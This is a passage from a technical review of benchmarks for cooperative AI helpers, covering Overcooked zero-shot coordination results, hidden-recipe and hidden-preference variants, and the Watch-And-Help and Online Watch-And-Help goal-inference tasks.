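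The table shows their average scores in self-play and cross-play, and the gap between the two. One gap is off by a point because of rounding.

| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Wider starts: self-play | Wider starts: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
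| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

Two of the layouts had almost no gap to begin with. In two others, the wider starting states reduced the loss with a new partner, from about three soups per game to less than half a soup in Forced Coordination and from about five soups to two in Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues concluded that most of the difficulty came from unfamiliar states, and that the original kitchens are therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

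Agents improved more on Coordination Ring than the gap between self-play and cross-play suggests. Cross-play scores more than doubled, from 96 to 198, but self-play scores also rose because some agents found strategies worth about 300 points, which widened the gap. When the new agents played with strangers, they scored only 16 points below the original self-play score of 214. Some of the remaining gap may be a real disagreement about conventions, since the cooks can go round the ring in either direction.

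### Does the same explanation hold for people?

The experiment explains why these agents failed with one another, but it is weaker evidence about why agents fail with people. One reason is that the saved states came from games among the same ten agents that later played together in the test, so each agent had practised in the situations that its future partners would create. Nobody can collect such states from a person the agent has never met. Games recorded from other people might be a reasonable substitute, but Gessler and colleagues didn't try this or test their agents with people.

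People also differ from one another more than ten agents trained by the same method do, as Gessler and colleagues acknowledge. They also accept that the old kitchens were challenging for agents that had to work with partners of varied skill. The 2019 planning program's poor performance is also hard to explain by unfamiliar states alone. It could plan from any state, but did badly because it was wrong about how its partner would move. However, that evidence comes from only two layouts.

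Two later studies tried other ways to widen an agent's experience and did test the results with people. Carroll's team had proposed training one agent on many different kitchens so that it would have to learn more general habits, and the first study did something close to this. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that can generate about 10^17 solvable kitchens, and trained agents in self-play on a stream of them. They left out the five standard layouts, but the agents still had higher cross-play scores, averaged over those five, than rivals trained on each layout specifically. On 100 new kitchens, two of the rival methods scored zero.

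The ranking was different when the agents played with people. Eighty participants played either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agents scored lower than E3T, a rival agent that had trained in those kitchens with a partner that sometimes acted at random. But participants rated the new agents as better partners and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent may lose points by adapting to a person who plays badly.

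*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes high cross-play between runs of the same method as necessary but not sufficient for playing well with strangers. This is a good reason not to treat cross-play as a substitute for human trials.

The second study, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), made the partners more varied. They lost reward whenever they came close to a chosen state, which made them find another way to do the job. For example, a partner that avoids one corridor has to take a different route to the pots. The program gradually learned not to block essential states, such as picking up a plate. The main agent trained partly with copies of itself and partly with these partners, without knowing which states they were avoiding.

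| Layout | Plain self-play training: self-play | Plain self-play training: cross-play | State blocking: self-play | State blocking: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 257 | 256 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 500 | 499 | 500 | 493 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 333 | 316 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 193 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 246 | 168 |

The plain agents here did far worse with new partners than those of Gessler and colleagues. In Forced Coordination, they lost 190 points, compared with 61 in the earlier study, although their self-play scores were almost the same. The two teams used different neural networks and training settings, so the size of the loss depends on more than the kitchen. A new method can therefore look more or less impressive depending on how the baseline was trained.

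State blocking greatly reduced the gap in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, and the partners were essential to this. When Kang and colleagues removed them from training in Counter Circuit, the cross-play score fell from 168 to 38. But a partner that behaves differently also leads the agent into different states, so the study can't separate the effects of unfamiliar states and unfamiliar plans.

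The method also had the highest scores on all five layouts with human proxies and with 40 real participants, although agents generally scored lower with people than with other agents. This suggests that an agent can learn to work with people in these kitchens without human data. The results leave open whether human data would help, because neither Kang and colleagues nor Jha and colleagues included a helper trained with a cloned person in their comparisons.

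Gessler and colleagues responded to the weakness they had found by designing new kitchen layouts in which some information, such as the recipe, can be visible to only one cook. A wider range of starting states still left large gaps in most of these layouts. Chirra and colleagues have since closed much of the gap with policies that language models write as computer code.

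## Overcooked variants that hide a recipe or a preference

Researchers have hidden information from the helper in Overcooked in two main ways. Some vary the recipe and show it to only the helper's partner. Others keep the scoring the same but train the helper with partners who have private preferences, such as a dislike of onions. Both approaches leave the helper unsure what its partner will do, but only a hidden recipe changes which soup is correct.

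### A recipe that only one cook can see

OvercookedV2, a redesigned kitchen by Gessler and colleagues, can stock several ingredients, and a recipe is any combination of three. The game draws a recipe at random at the start of each episode and, in the experiments described here, after each successful delivery. A tile called the recipe indicator displays the current recipe, but each cook sees only the tiles within two squares of them. If the layout keeps one cook out of range, only the other can see what to make. Because the recipes and the cooks' starting positions are random, memorized scripts can't solve these kitchens, as they could in principle solve the original ones.

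A correct soup still earns 20 points, but a wrong one now loses 20. The main test layouts have two recipes, each made from three of the same ingredient, so without the penalty a cook could score points by ignoring its partner and alternating between the two soups. Gessler and colleagues calculate that the penalty reduces this strategy's expected score to zero, the same score two idle cooks would get. A pair that scores well above zero must be getting information about the recipe.

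Some layouts have a button that displays the recipe for a limited time. Each press deducts 5 points, according to Chirra and colleagues, who later used the same kitchens. A pair that presses the button once for every soup therefore earns 15 points per soup instead of 20.

### What the uninformed cook has to go on

In the grounded coordination layouts, one cook sees the recipe indicator and the other has to make the soup. The informed cook could signal the recipe by putting an ingredient on a counter or moving in a particular way, but these signals have only the meaning the two cooks have learned to expect. The layouts are called "grounded" because they also have a button that shows the actual recipe, regardless of what either cook intends. Agents that train together have a reason to avoid the button, because using it loses them 5 points and a private signal does not.

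The test-time protocol formation layouts have no button, but the cooks find out whether each delivery was correct, so they can work out a code during the game. Suppose the informed cook stands by the left-hand counter and the other cook, guessing, delivers onion soup. Standing on the left probably means onions if the soup is right, and the other ingredient if it is wrong. With two recipes and a consistent partner, one delivery is enough in principle to learn the code, so a flexible cook loses little by guessing, but one that never changes its interpretation may make the wrong soup for the whole game.

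The demo cook layouts have no button and no feedback on deliveries, but the informed cook can reveal the recipe by putting an ingredient into a shared pot. Adding an onion is a step in making onion soup, so the other cook can treat it as evidence of that recipe without any agreed code. Similarly, a helper in ChefWorld can learn something from seeing someone reach for the spinach.

### Cross-play with a hidden recipe

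Gessler and colleagues trained agents with ten random seeds per method and tested them over 500 episodes. They tried ordinary self-play, the wider range of starting states from their earlier experiment, and two methods designed for working with unfamiliar partners.

Other-play randomly swaps the two ingredients in what each agent sees during training. A code such as "left counter means onions" then doesn't work, because one agent may see an onion where its partner sees the other ingredient. Agents can still adopt some arbitrary codes, because "cook the opposite of what I put down" works as well under the swap as "cook the same". Fictitious co-play trains one agent with eight self-play agents and earlier versions of them.

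The table shows average scores. The last column comes from Chirra and colleagues, who had the language model GPT-6 Astra write the cooks' policies as programs. They used six independent runs and 1,024 games per pairing.

| Layout | Self-play, own partner | Self-play, new partner | Wider starts, new partner | Other-play, new partner | Fictitious co-play, new partner | GPT-6 Astra's programs, new partner |
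|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 | 137 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 | 150 |
| Test-time, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 | 155 |
| Test-time, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 | 177 |
| Demo cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 | 191 |
| Demo cook, wide | 195 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 | 211 |

In four of the six layouts, self-play agents scored worse with a new partner than if both had stood still. In recordings, the agents signalled by, for example, putting an ingredient on the middle counter. With new partners, they stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup. Their average score in the simple grounded layout was −55, with a standard deviation of 124, as one might expect if some new partners happened to use the same code and others used the reverse.

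The demo cook layouts were the only ones in which self-play agents scored above zero with strangers. Training from a wider range of starting states raised the score from 36 to 112 in the simple version, so much of the remaining trouble there seems to have come from unfamiliar situations rather than misread signals. It added only 20 points in the wide version. It also helped in the simple grounded and test-time layouts, but scores there stayed below zero because an agent can't learn what a stranger's code means just by seeing more situations.

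GPT-6 Astra's programs did far better. In each run, the model had up to two hours to write and revise a policy, which it could test only by pairing it with a copy of itself. Its instructions explained that the real partners would come from independent runs and warned against private conventions. These instructions seem to matter, because when Chirra and colleagues asked models to maximize the self-play score instead, the more capable models scored higher in self-play but their scores fell more with partners from other runs.

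Weaker models still struggled to form a code during play. In the simple test-time layout, programs written by GPT-5.5 scored 127 with their own partners and 33 with new ones.

Chirra and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorized solutions. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six layouts, and its programs also worked with new partners in two layouts designed for the study. Two Claude models could name all six, but no model could redraw any of them exactly. Another concern is that independent runs of a language model share the same training, so they may also share a sense of what an action is likely to mean. Chirra and colleagues accept this, but point out that human strangers share such an understanding too. They didn't test the programs with human cooks.

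### Codes and ordinary behaviour

OvercookedV2 is close to an assistance game, except that in the test-time layouts the helper finds out whether its soup was right, which gives it information about the reward.

A more serious difference is how the informed cook behaves. In the grounded layouts, the uninformed cook has to prepare the dishes, so the informed cook mainly contributes by signaling. In cross-play, the informed cook is another trained agent, which may have learned any code. A person who wants onion soup usually starts chopping onions rather than standing by a particular counter to signal it. A cross-play score of −55 shows that the agents' codes don't match, but not whether either agent could infer a goal from ordinary cooking.

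The demo cook layouts are better suited to that question, and so is a simpler kitchen that Gessler and colleagues adapted from Asymmetric Advantages. Its onions and broccoli can be combined into four recipes. Only the cook on the right can see the indicator, so the other cook, the helper, has to wait for a demonstration. The helper can rule out some recipes as ingredients go into the pot, but it can't be sure of the recipe until the third ingredient. After one onion, three recipes are still possible, and after two onions, two are.

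Gessler and colleagues considered this kitchen a limited coordination challenge, since the informed cook can demonstrate the recipe, an obvious solution that works with strangers. This makes the kitchen better suited to testing help, because a person might well demonstrate the recipe without being asked. The test would still need real people in the informed role. It would also need a comparison with a helper who can see the recipe indicator, to measure how many points the team loses when the recipe is hidden from the helper.

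### The partner who only wants tomatoes

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, hide a preference instead. In their layout Distant Tomato, the cooks can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. Either soup earns 20 points, but a mixture earns nothing. Tomato soup cooks in half the time, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup is the better choice overall.

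When Yu and colleagues trained a population of agents for fictitious co-play here, every agent learned to make only onion soup. The final helper trained only with these agents, so it learned the same habit. If a person put tomatoes in a pot, the helper added an onion and spoiled the soup.

The training partners had all been maximizing the game's score, which a person might not do. Yu and colleagues therefore gave some partners private rewards based on events in the kitchen. In Distant Tomato, for example, picking up a tomato could be worth 0, 10 or 20 points, and putting an onion in the pot −10, 0 or 10. A partner that drew 20 for tomatoes and −10 for onions would behave like someone who likes tomatoes and dislikes onions.

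They call the method hidden-utility self-play. It has three steps:

1. Draw 36 sets of private rewards at random. For each, train a partner to maximize its private reward while its teammate maximizes the game's score.
2. Keep 18 partners that differ widely in how often each event occurs, and add 18 ordinary agents at different stages of training.
3. Train a new helper with partners drawn from these 36. The helper doesn't see their private rewards and has to adapt to what they do.

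Yu and colleagues then tested the helper with scripted partners that it hadn't met in training. One partner only put tomatoes in pots. With it, helpers trained by three existing methods scored between 16 and 23 points, about one soup per game, while the new helper scored 278. With a partner that split its time evenly between tomatoes and deliveries, the helpers trained by existing methods scored 165 to 180 and the new one scored 235.

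Sixty volunteers, 12 for each of five layouts, first played freely and ranked their AI partners, then tried to score as many points as possible. In the Distant Tomato layout, the new helper added an average of 1.41 tomatoes to pots that already had tomatoes, while the other helpers added none. It also added fewer wrong ingredients to these pots, 0.21 on average compared with 0.37 to 0.41. When people preferred onions, it scored 340, within the others' range of 325 to 344, so its flexibility lowered its score little, if at all. Volunteers ranked it first in every layout except Coordination Ring.

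However, the method had some help in Distant Tomato. During training, Yu and colleagues gave the helper bonus points for fetching a tomato when a pot held only tomatoes and the partner wasn't already bringing one, and took points away for starting a pot with a tomato. Training bonuses shrank to nothing in the other layouts, but only by half in this one. The other methods appear to have had the same bonuses but could seldom earn them, since their training partners made onion soup. The comparison may therefore be fair, but the designers already knew that tomatoes would matter, and nobody could list every taste in advance in a real kitchen. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows the task has to choose the events.

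### Whose reward the helper maximizes

Distant Tomato looks more like everyday help than a grounded coordination layout does, because the person shows a preference by cooking. But it isn't an assistance game, because the helper's reward is the game's score, whatever the person wants. The helper goes along with the person's choice of tomatoes only because mixed soup earns nothing.

The score and the person's wishes happen to agree in this kitchen because both soups are worth 20 points. If tomato soup were worth only 5, a helper trained this way might do better by getting to the pot first and filling it with onions. The difference is clearer with another scripted partner, which keeps putting plates on the counters. In Coordination Ring, the new helper scored 115 with this partner, compared with 94 to 107 for the other methods. The helper earned those points by making soup despite the plates,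 and nothing in its reward encouraged it to help the partner put plates out.

Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing is a good strategy under some private reward, so their method can in principle represent any partner who doesn't adapt. It also means that the private reward needn't be something the person wants. The same reward would describe someone who puts plates on the counter by mistake and someone who enjoys doing it. The helper therefore faces plan uncertainty. The game could test helping under goal uncertainty if it scored the pair by the partner's private reward and hid that reward from the helper.

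Yu and colleagues treated people's opinions as their most important measure, because the score may not reflect how well a helper serves someone with unusual tastes. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), which trained agents with varied weights on their behaviour, also asked people which partner they preferred. These agents scored higher with people than self-play agents did in every layout except Forced Coordination.

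### Other things to infer in the kitchen

Many Overcooked studies are about inferring a partner's intention, which is often only the partner's next move. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) reverse the roles and help the person predict what the AI will do. They trained a program on recordings of an agent's games to predict the agent's next three actions, then showed the predictions on the screen as arrows and icons.

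One group of the 87 participants saw these predictions, another saw random ones and a third saw none. The trained predictions raised scores in four of five layouts. The exception was a kitchen in which the cooks naturally divided the work and rarely crossed paths. Predictions were usually less accurate when the agent played with people than with other programs. In one layout, accuracy fell from 76% to 60%. A helper that learns to interpret simulated partners could also be less accurate with real ones. But everyone in this experiment knew that the goal was to make as much soup as possible.

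In *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), the helper learns what people want from what they type or say while they cook. Someone might ask for three chopped tomatoes and then say "one more", so the helper has to remember the first request. Someone might also mention that an order is about to expire, which is a request to cook it. A large language model interprets the request, a smaller and faster one chooses the next task, and a script moves the character. The full system scored about 50% more than versions with parts missing. The current orders are part of the game, though, so the helper only has to infer which job the person wants done next.

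*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets each cook in Counter Circuit see only a five-by-five area, so the helper can lose sight of its partner. The helper keeps estimating where an unseen partner is and what it will do next. It scored 402, compared with 350 and 326 for two rival methods. In a similar game, *Burrito*, these estimates helped most with partners who spent the most time out of sight. Sixty-six people also played that game and ranked this helper first more often than either rival. Seeing less of a person also gives the helper less evidence about their goal, but these tests don't measure that separately.

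Other variants hide what the partner can do. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses partners that can't pick up vegetables, can't cut or deliver, or can't handle plates or deliver. It finds that abilities explain only part of what a partner does in Overcooked, because several plans often work equally well and the choice between them depends on convention.

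In *NestRL* (2026), one kitchen has six recipes of two ingredients each, and a partner can make only two of the six. Neither cook can reach everything, so they must make each dish together. No ingredient appears in more than one recipe, so if the partner picks up lettuce, the helper can tell at once that the dish is lettuce and onion, and can start on the onion. A test of goal inference needs this kind of timely evidence from ordinary cooking. But every finished dish earns 10 points, so the partner's choice reflects its ability and plan rather than a preference. If only the dish that the partner wanted earned points, the same kitchen would test whether the helper could infer a goal.

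An agent learns to infer things about its partner only when doing so improves its performance. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) studies agents with memory in Overcooked-AI and argues that a proper test needs "collaborative pressure", meaning that the best strategy depends on something hidden about the partner.

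## Watch-And-Help: learning the goal from one demonstration

Watch-And-Help takes place in simulated furnished apartments, where a simulated person called Alice has a specific goal, such as putting two plates and a wine glass on the dinner table. The helper doesn't know the goal at first. It watches Alice complete the task once by herself, then helps her do it again in a different apartment. The test, introduced in *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020), measures both how well the helper recognises the goal and how much faster Alice finishes with its help.

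### The apartments and the goals

The simulator is VirtualHome-Social, an extension of the earlier VirtualHome program. It has seven apartments, and several characters can act in them at once. A character can walk up to a metre per step, open and close containers, pick things up and put them down. Characters can handle only what they can see, so their options change from step to step, with an average of 167. The simulator can produce camera images, but the helpers in the original experiments received a list of the visible objects, their states and their relative positions, so they didn't have to recognise objects from images.

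A goal is a set of predicates with counts, such as "ON(plate, dinnertable): 2; ON(wineglass, dinnertable): 1". Any two plates satisfy the first predicate. Each goal has two to eight predicates, and the 30 predicate types are grouped into five household activities.

| Activity | Predicate types | What the goal can include |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the table | 4 | Plates, forks, water glasses and wine glasses on the dinner table |
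| Putting away groceries | 7 | Cupcakes, pancakes, pound cakes, puddings, apples, juice and wine in the fridge |
| Preparing a meal | 8 | The same food and drink, or a coffee pot, on the dinner table |
| Washing dishes | 4 | Plates, forks, water glasses and wine glasses in the dishwasher |
| Reading a book | 7 | Alice on the sofa, Alice holding a book, and cupcakes, puddings, apples, juice and wine on the coffee table |

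The same objects appear in several activities. A bottle of wine may belong in the fridge, on the dinner table or on the coffee table, so a helper that fetches the wine without knowing the goal may put it in the wrong place.

Watch-And-Help has 1,011 training tasks and two test sets of 100 tasks each. In training and in the first test set, all of a goal's predicates come from one activity. The second test set mixes two activities, such as putting away groceries and washing dishes. The test goals combine predicates in ways that don't occur in training. The helping takes place in two apartments that the helper has never seen, so copying Alice's route from the demonstration would be useless.

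An episode ends in success when every predicate in the goal is true, and in failure after 250 steps. Puig and colleagues report the success rate, the speedup and a combined reward, which is 1 for success minus 0.004 for every step. Finishing in 100 steps earns 0.6, finishing just before the limit earns about 0, and failing earns −1.

### How Alice decides what to do

Alice sees only objects that are in the same room as her and not inside a closed container. She knows which objects exist in the apartment but not where they are, so she keeps a probability for each place an object could be. At first, she treats all places as equally likely. If she opens a cabinet and finds an apple but no wine glass, she rules out that cabinet for the wine glass.

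She makes a new plan at every step:

1. She draws one possible arrangement of the apartment from her beliefs. She keeps her earlier guesses about where things are unless she has seen that they are wrong.
2. She chooses an order for the remaining predicates with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that simulates many sequences of choices and explores the promising ones further. At this point she also settles on particular objects, such as which plate to use.
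3. A second planner works backwards from the first predicate on the list until it reaches something she can do now. To put a glass in the dishwasher, she has to be holding it, so she first has to walk over to it.
4. She takes that one action and starts again.

This takes about 0.05 seconds per step. The resulting behaviour is reasonable but not optimal, and Alice sometimes searches the rooms in an odd order.

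In the terms of the assistance game, Alice's policy is fixed. She replans when the helper moves something, but she doesn't consider why the helper moved it, and she doesn't try to teach. The person in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paperclip example changes what they make because a robot is watching, whereas Alice would give the same demonstration if no one were there.

### The helpers

Every helper that infers the goal uses the same classifier, a neural network that encodes the visible objects at each step of the demonstration and combines the steps into one summary. Each of 30 small classifiers then uses this summary to predict how many times one type of predicate appears in the goal, which may be zero. Puig and colleagues provided 5,303 extra demonstrations, labelled with the true goals, for training.

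The helper then treats the classifier's answer as the goal. Puig and colleagues compared three ways of acting on it:

- The hierarchical planner is the same program that controls Alice, but with its own view of the apartment and its own beliefs about where things are.
- The hybrid helper uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning to choose the next predicate, and leaves the individual actions to the backward planner. In training, it earned 2 points whenever a predicate in the goal became true, whether it or Alice had done the work, and lost 0.1 points per step.
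- The fully learned helper also replaces the backward planner with a learned policy, which practised alone for 100,000 episodes of picking things up and 26,000 of putting them in the right place.

For comparison, Watch-And-Help tested Alice alone, a helper that acts at random, and versions of the planner that pursue a random goal or the true one. It also tested a planner that knows the true goal and where everything is, first with the ordinary Alice and then with an Alice who also knows where everything is.

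The true-goal planner also receives Alice's plan and removes whatever she is about to do from its own options. The inferred-goal planner doesn't receive her plan, so the gap between the two reflects uncertainty about her plan as well as her goal. Measuring the value of knowing the goal would require giving Alice's plan to both planners or to neither.

### Recognising what Alice wanted

The table shows how well different versions of the classifier recognised the goal. The F1 score combines precision (the fraction of inferred predicates that are correct) and recall (the fraction of true predicates that are inferred).

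| What the classifier receives | Test tasks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible objects throughout the demonstration | One activity | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Visible objects at the end only | One activity | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Alice's actions | One activity | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Visible objects throughout the demonstration | Two activities | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Chance level | One activity | 0.08 | 0.09 |

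The last moment of the demonstration alone reveals most of the goal, because Alice has achieved it by then. The list of her actions reveals nearly all of it, since someone who twice puts a plate on the dinner table and then stops presumably wanted two plates there. The classifier therefore has to recognise a finished task, which is easier than guessing the dish from the first ingredient, as the helper must do in ChefWorld.

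Performance fell sharply on the mixed tasks. In training, a goal that included plates in the dishwasher never included anything in the fridge, and the classifier could learn this pattern along with what Alice's behaviour indicated about her goal. Puig and colleagues concluded that the classifier had overfitted to the combinations in its training data. In a real household, someone may well want to load the dishwasher and put the juice in the fridge.

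### Right goals and wrong goals

On the single-activity tasks, the planner and the hybrid helper were effective with inferred goals. The planner given the true goal did best among the helpers that didn't know where everything was. The fully learned helper was no better than one that acted at random. It usually picked up the right object but failed to put it where it belonged.

*Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review of research on how machines model other minds, describes the approach behind this test as "verifying understanding through collaboration". But a low score doesn't necessarily show poor understanding. The fully learned helper had the same kind of information about the goal as the hybrid helper and used the same policy to choose predicates, so it scored low because it carried out the task poorly. The separate precision and recall figures are better evidence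 of how well these helpers understood Alice.

The planner with a random goal was worse than no help, because it was competent enough to keep undoing Alice's work. Its goal conflicted with hers in 40% of episodes, and in 65% when she was putting away groceries or preparing a meal. This may be because food has three possible destinations in these apartments, while dishes have only two.

In a 2021 conference talk, Puig and colleagues described a case where Alice wants a glass and two forks on the table, but the helper is trying to put a glass in the dishwasher. If both choose the same glass, they can keep moving it between the table and the dishwasher until time runs out. Real players avoided these loops by dealing with other objects first.

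Watch-And-Help therefore penalises wrong help, but only when it delays Alice.

Wrong goals also seem to have caused failures on the mixed tasks. Alice succeeded 95.4% of the time alone but only 88.6% with the planner's help, although the average speedup was 0.21. Puig and colleagues ran each test task five times, so over 500 runs these rates correspond to 23 failures without help and 57 with it.

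The helper could raise the average speedup while more than doubling the number of failures, because a short episode can raise the average more than a failure lowers it. Suppose Alice needs 125 steps alone. If help reduces this to 50, the speedup is 1.5. If she gets into a loop with the helper and fails, and the failure counts as 250 steps, the speedup is −0.5. One such success outweighs two failures, even though Alice would probably prefer reliably getting the dishes done to sometimes getting them done faster.

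Puig and colleagues attribute the weaker performance on mixed tasks to poorer goal recognition. That is plausible, since about a third of the predicates the classifier inferred were wrong, and it missed more than a third of the true ones. But they report results on these tasks only for Alice alone and for the planner with inferred goals. Running the true-goal planner on the same tasks would show how much of the decline came from wrong goals and how much from the tasks being longer or more awkward.

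### Why random actions can help

A helper that acts at random sometimes speeds Alice up, mainly by opening containers. In another example from the talk, the helper opens a cabinet while Alice is looking for wine, revealing the bottle. Alice sees it, updates her beliefs and walks straight to it to get it.

If the helper opens a cabinet and finds it empty, that still helps Alice because she has one fewer to search. Suppose, to simplify, that the wine is equally likely to be in any of four closed cabinets in the same room. Alone, Alice has to open 2.5 cabinets on average. If the helper has already opened one at random, there is a one in four chance that she can see the wine and needn't open any. Otherwise three cabinets remain, and she opens two on average. Her overall average falls to 1.5.

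This kind of help works for almost any goal, as with the shared cupboard in the earlier plate-and-glass example. A random helper provides it only occasionally, and its results didn't differ significantly from those of Alice alone (p = 0.17). A helper that went from room to room opening every container might do much better without learning anything about Alice. Puig and colleagues didn't test such a helper, so their results don't show how much of the inferring helpers' speedup it could match.

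The helper can also slow Alice down. If it takes an apple from a cabinet while she is elsewhere, she may still believe the apple is there and go back for it. The helper can also get in her way, because its planner chooses which objects to move without accounting for the paths the two of them will take.

### Watching and helping as separate stages

Separating the two stages makes it easier to find out what went wrong. Researchers can measure goal recognition on its own, then give the helper the true goal and see how well it acts. *WatchAct* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar separation with videos of real people handling objects. A robot watches the video, receives an instruction such as "put everything back where it came from", and then works alone in a simulated copy of the scene.

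People who watched these videos wrote correct plans 97.1% of the time, compared with 36.8% for Gemini-3.1-Pro, the best of nine models tested. But the robot controller in the best combined system completed 16.3% of tasks with Gemini's plans and 21.5% with correct plans, so perfect understanding of the videos would have raised the system's score by only about five percentage points.

The separation also lets researchers use the helping stage without the watching stage. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*, created Communicative Watch-And-Help, in which two agents can message each other and both know the goal. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, use the same version and load the common goal into each agent's memory at the start. The agents are still uncertain where objects are and what their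 partner intends to do. *LoTa-Bench* (2024) adds written instructions to the helping tasks to test language-model planners. A good score on one of these versions therefore isn't evidence that a helper can infer a goal by watching.

In the original test, separating the watching stage from the helping stage mainly removes the choice of when to act. By the time the helper meets Alice, it has all the evidence it will ever use, so it gains nothing by waiting. It also treats the goal it inferred as certain. A helper that was unsure whether Alice wanted the glass on the table or in the dishwasher could find the glass and hand it to her, but these planners have no reason to prefer this cautious move.

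The helpers also can't recover from a misunderstanding. If Alice takes a glass out of the dishwasher and puts it back on the table, the helper probably has the wrong goal, but it will keep pursuing it. Puig and colleagues recognised this problem and called for helpers that revise their inferences when Alice corrects them.

The test also assumes that Alice wants exactly what she wanted last time, including the same number of forks. In a real home, a helper that watched someone set the table for two yesterday would still have to find out whether there are guests tonight. More recent work on goal inference, such as *MindZero* (2026), uses Online Watch-And-Help, in which the helper has to infer the goal while the person is already working toward it.

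## Online Watch-And-Help: inferring the goal while helping

Online Watch-And-Help uses simulated apartments like those in Watch-And-Help but removes the demonstration, so the helper has to decide when it knows enough about the person's goal to act. It may carry plates to the wrong table if it starts immediately, but there may be nothing left to fetch by the time it is certain. *NOPA* introduced the test and a method for it in 2023, and later researchers have used it to test whether language models can infer a person's goal quickly enough to be useful.

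The helper's own actions also make Alice's goal harder to infer. In a demonstration, objects move only because Alice wants them somewhere else. In the online version, a plate may be on the table because the helper put it there by mistake.

### The 661 goals

Each goal belongs to one of five household tasks, and the helper isn't told which.

| Task | What the person wants | Possible goals |
|---|---|---|
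| Set the table | One to three each of plates, forks and one kind of glass (water or wine), on the kitchen table or the coffee table | 12 |
| Load the dishwasher | Three to seven objects, chosen from forks, plates, water glasses and wine glasses | 315 |
| Stock the fridge | Three to seven objects, chosen from salmon, apples, cupcakes and puddings | 315 |
| Prepare a meal | One to three each of salmon, apples and one kind of dessert (cupcake or pudding), on the kitchen table, the coffee table or the stove | 18 |
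| Get snacks | A remote control, a condiment and chips on the coffee table | 1 |

For the dishwasher and the fridge, only the number of objects of each kind matters. A goal with n objects can be represented as a row of n objects with three dividers separating the four kinds. The row has n + 3 places, and choosing three of them for the dividers determines the goal, so there are (n + 3)(n + 2)(n + 1)/6 possible goals. For three, four, five, six and seven objects, that gives 20, 35, 56, 84 and 120, a total of 315.

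These two tasks account for 630 of the 661 goals, but they aren't necessarily the hardest to help with, because in each one everything goes to one place and the goals overlap a lot. Of the 315 fridge goals, 205 include at least one apple. If all 315 are equally likely, a helper that knows only that the person is stocking the fridge can fetch an apple and be right 65% of the time. Setting the table has far fewer goals, but there are two possible tables, and someone has to move any plate that ends up on the wrong one.

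Both characters can see everything in the apartment, so only Alice's goal is hidden from the helper. In Watch-And-Help, a helper could save Alice time just by opening cabinets, but in the online version she would already know where the wine is. Removing much of the help that would be useful whatever her goal makes a high score better evidence that the helper inferred it.

### Proposing goals and checking them

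The helper in *NOPA* keeps a set of guesses about the goal and updates it as follows:

1. A neural network compares the apartment now with the apartment at the start and proposes 20 goals. Some of them may be identical.
2. For each proposal, a planner predicts what the person would do over the next 15 steps.
3. When the person acts, the helper drops every proposal whose predicted plan doesn't include that action.
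4. After 15 steps, or as soon as no proposals remain, the network proposes 20 new ones.

The helper estimates each predicate's probability as the share of remaining proposals that include it. If 12 of 15 remaining proposals include a fork on the kitchen table, that predicate gets a probability of 80%.

This is a rough version of the Bayesian update described earlier. The helper treats an action as either possible or impossible under each goal, rather than weighing how likely it is. One odd action by the person can therefore eliminate the right goal until the network proposes it again. The action doesn't have to happen at the predicted time, though, as long as it appears somewhere in the predicted plan.

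The check also predicts the simulated person's actions with the same planner that controls that person, an advantage it wouldn't have in a real home. Even so, the helpers ranked in the same order in a small trial with ten real people.

The network was trained on 6,000 episodes in which the simulated person worked alone. Its input is only the first and current states of the apartment, because a full history of changes would differ from the training data once a helper joined in. But these two states don't show who moved what. If the helper misplaced a plate, the network could assign a higher probability to the goal of putting plates there. The planning check gives some protection against this, because it uses only the person's actions.

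### Choosing what to do next

To decide how to help, the helper considers subgoals, such as "a plate is on the kitchen table" or "the person is holding a plate". It gives each one a value:

V = w₁ × p × max(L_person − L_helper, 0) − w₂ × L_helper − w₃ × ΔD

Here p is the share of remaining proposals in which the subgoal occurs, either as part of the goal or on the way to it. L_person and L_helper are the numbers of steps the person and the helper would each need to achieve it, so the first term is the time the helper can expect to save. The second term is a penalty for the helper's own effort. ΔD is how much further the apartment would be from its original state. The weights are 1, 1 and 5. The helper takes one step towards the subgoal with the highest value and then recalculates.

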